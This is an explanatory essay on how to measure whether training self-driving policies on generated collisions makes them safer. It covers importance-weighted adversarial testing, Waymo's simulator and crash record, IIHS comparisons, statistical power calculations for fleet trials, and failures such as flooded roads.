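Liu and colleagues also recreated two scenarios with a real automated vehicle on a closed road, and ran each 15 times. In one, a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 runs. In the other, a scooter accelerated towards the vehicle as it turned left, and the vehicle failed to change its path in 9 runs. The vehicle failed this often even though the team had limited its speed for safety.

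In these runs, the two scenarios caused failures in a physical vehicle with real sensors, which is evidence that they are realistic. The team did not run the same vehicle before and after training, so the runs do not show whether the training helped.

Fifteen runs would also be too few to detect anything but a large improvement. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 11 failures in 15 runs is 45 to 92 per cent. If a retrained vehicle failed in 5 of 15 runs, less than half as often, the difference would still not be significant at the 5 per cent level in an exact test. It would be significant only if the vehicle failed in 4 runs or fewer.

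### From test results to road risk

Even a perfect track test measures only how often a vehicle crashes once a dangerous situation has arisen. The risk on the road also depends on how often such situations arise:

crashes per million miles = Σᵢ eᵢ pᵢ,

where eᵢ is the exposure, meaning the number of times per million miles that the vehicle meets situation i, and pᵢ is the probability that it crashes when it does. The situations must cover all driving without overlapping.

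Here is an invented example in which training on generated collisions halves the crash probability in both kinds of dangerous situation:

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Crash probability before | Crash probability after | Crashes before | Crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 100,000 | 4 in a million | 4 in a million | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Close cut-in | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
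| Oncoming car in the lane | 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 0.70 | 0.55 |

A test of generated collisions would show a 50 per cent improvement, but the crash rate on the road would fall by only 21 per cent. If the retrained policy also became slightly worse at following other cars, with 6 crashes per million encounters instead of 4, the overall crash rate would rise to 0.75 and the training would have made driving more dangerous. Tuning STRIVE's planner on hard scenes caused the same problem.

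Generated collisions can't provide either number in the formula. Exposure has to come from records of ordinary traffic. The crash probability measured on generated cut-ins is too high, because the optimizer picks unusually dangerous ones, and a policy will crash in more of those than in typical ones.

### Recovering natural crash rates from adversarial tests

Importance weighting solves both problems if the developer knows how likely each test was. Let P(x) be the probability that a sequence of traffic behaviour x occurs in natural driving, and q(x) the probability that the test environment produces it. Each crash then counts not as 1 but as

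W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

The estimated natural crash rate is the sum of these weights over all the crashes, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose a sharp cut-in happens in 1 of every 100,000 tests in natural traffic, and the vehicle crashes in one fifth of these cut-ins and never otherwise. The natural crash rate is then 2 in a million tests. A test environment that produces the cut-in once in every 100 tests will cause about 200 crashes in 100,000 tests. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001, so the estimated crash rate is 200 × 0.001/100,000, or 2 in a million. The same number of tests in natural traffic would produce about one cut-in and probably no crash.

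Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained a test environment of this kind. Most of its vehicles behave as they would in natural traffic. At selected moments, the most dangerous one makes an adversarial manoeuvre, with a probability that a neural network sets. Changing so few decisions keeps the weights manageable, since each weight is a product over all the time steps,

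W(x) = Πₖ P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ),

where sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ the vehicles' manoeuvres.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, and its only reward is a penalty after each crash,

r = −W_new(x) · W_data(x).

Here W_new uses the probabilities of the environment being trained, and W_data uses those of a fixed environment that generates the training data. Averaged over that data, the penalty equals the average squared weight of a crash in the environment being trained, which determines how much the estimated crash rate varies between batches of tests. The network therefore learns to produce a crash often if it is relatively likely in natural traffic, rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

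Learning is difficult because almost no moments in ordinary driving affect whether a crash happens. "Dense" reinforcement learning drops every moment when no crash is close and joins the rest together. In a simpler demonstration, where the network only had to cause crashes, Feng and colleagues removed 99.3 per cent of time steps this way. The network then learned to raise the crash rate, while one trained on all the steps did not.

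In 400-metre tests on a simulated two-lane motorway, the vehicle under test crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests in the adversarial environment and 1.58 of every 10 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates matched within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30 per cent took about 91,000 tests in the adversarial environment, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

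Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln car on two tracks. A simulator tracked the car's position and added virtual traffic to what the car perceived, so it could brake and steer in response to vehicles that could not damage it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one. The researchers calculate that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

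A developer could test a policy this way before and after training on generated collisions. Feng and colleagues did not do this, and they leave training in such environments to future work. Detecting a 20 per cent difference between two versions would take roughly ten times the number of tests needed to reach the target precision. On the motorway track, that is about 1,600 tests per version, which would take a lot of track time but is feasible.

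The method has two conditions that are hard to meet. The test environment must give some probability to every natural event that could cause a crash, or the estimate will leave those crashes out. KING and STRIVE fail the first condition because each search returns one optimized crash without a probability. The model of natural driving must also be accurate. If it makes sharp cut-ins ten times too rare, the estimated number of crashes from cut-ins will be ten times too low, however many tests the developer runs.

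### Waymo's simulator and its crash record

Waymo has the most extensive published record of driverless operation, and it also relies heavily on simulation. In February 2026 it introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces camera images and matching lidar data for scenes its cars may never have encountered (Waymo, 2026). The model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos.

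Engineers can control the simulation by specifying how the ego vehicle drives, by placing other road users or by describing a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a wrong-way driver, a tornado and an elephant. According to Waymo, scenes stay realistic even when the simulated car takes a very different route from the recorded one, a situation in which Gaussian splatting fails for lack of images. This would remove an important limit on methods like SimScale, which can move the car only a short distance.

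Waymo describes the model as both preparation for rare events and a stricter safety benchmark. Waymo does not report how much of the policy's training uses generated scenes, or how crash rates compare with and without them.

Waymo's crash record is impressive. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with Waymo's estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

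| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police reports. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive, and it also adjusts the injury figures for unreported crashes.

An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in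 Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Waymo's breakdown by crash type partly matches the simulated results. At junctions, its cars were in 12 vehicle-to-vehicle crashes that deployed an airbag, compared with an expected 241 for human drivers. For head-on crashes the figures were 9 and 13, which is not a significant difference. In simulation, fine-tuning also helped camera-based planners least against frontal threats. Waymo's counts include crashes that the other driver caused, and nine head-on crashes are too few to support much of a conclusion.

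### Why fleet figures cannot isolate the training

The comparison with human drivers measures the whole system. Waymo's cars have lidar, cameras and detailed maps, and they are never driven drunk or tired. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the cars are restricted to urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Any of these could account for much of the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, so the figures don't show whether generated collisions contributed to it.

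Comparing Waymo's crash rates before and after a software update also would not show whether generated training cases reduce crashes. Over the same months, the company may have entered a new city, changed its hardware or altered other parts of the software. A fair test would randomly assign cars in the same cities, at the same time, to two software versions that differ only in whether their training included generated cases.

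Such a test would need a very large number of miles. Suppose that both versions drive the same distance, the old one has N crashes and the new one is expected to have rN. Crash counts vary from chance with a variance about equal to their mean, so the difference between the two has a standard deviation of √(N(1 + r)). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the 5 per cent significance level, the test needs

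N = (1.96 + 0.84)² (1 + r) / (1 − r)².

For a 20 per cent reduction, r = 0.8 and N is about 353. The next table converts this into miles, using IIHS's count for the first row and Waymo's current rates for the others. The last column assumes that the two versions share a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, slightly less than the weekly total Waymo reports.

| Outcome | Crashes per million miles | Miles per version | Duration of the test |
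|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that a person would report to the police | 1.28 | 276 million | 2.6 years |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 527 million | 5 years |
| Airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.2 billion | 12 years |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | about 35 billion | over 300 years |

The developer would want to replace both versions long before most of these tests ended. Each new test also takes longer as the cars become safer, because crashes become rarer.

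Larger improvements are easier to detect. Detecting a halving of the injury crash rate would require only 47 crashes in the old version's group, or about 70 million miles per version, which the fleet could drive in eight months. If generated collisions cut crashes on public roads by more than half, as they did in KING's Town10 tests, a company of Waymo's size could measure the reduction, though the exposure formula suggests that the effect on all driving would be smaller.

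Developers could also count more frequent events, such as minor contacts or hard braking. Minor contacts are a poor substitute for injuries, since in 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mile per hour. Hard braking is misleading because training on generated collisions often teaches a policy to brake, which could increase hard braking while reducing crashes.

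### Flooded roads and other failures without an adversary

In 2026, flooded roads led to recalls of self-driving cars. Even extensive training against adversarial traffic probably would not prevent this kind of failure, because other vehicles do not cause it.

On an empty flooded street, KING's search would have no adversary to move. The map would still mark the lane as drivable, so ChauffeurNet's on-road loss would be zero for a path into the water. A privileged expert that brakes only for other road users would also drive into the water, and its driving would become the training label.

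Importance weighting alone does not fill the gap. Feng and colleagues describe six standard layers of a driving scenario, including road geometry, moving objects and environmental conditions such as weather. Their environment mainly varies road geometry and moving objects. They suggest adding weather, but this would require data on how often each condition occurs.

Waymo's World Model has generated a scene of a suburban cul-de-sac under standing water, with furniture floating in it. To train a policy on such a scene, a developer would also need a correct response and a way to score failure. The correct response depends on the water's depth, which may be impossible to tell from its surface. Waymo does not report how its policy behaved in the simulated flood.

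Crash statistics may also miss these failures. If a car stalls in half a metre of water without hitting anything, injuring anyone or setting off an airbag, it appears in none of the rates above.
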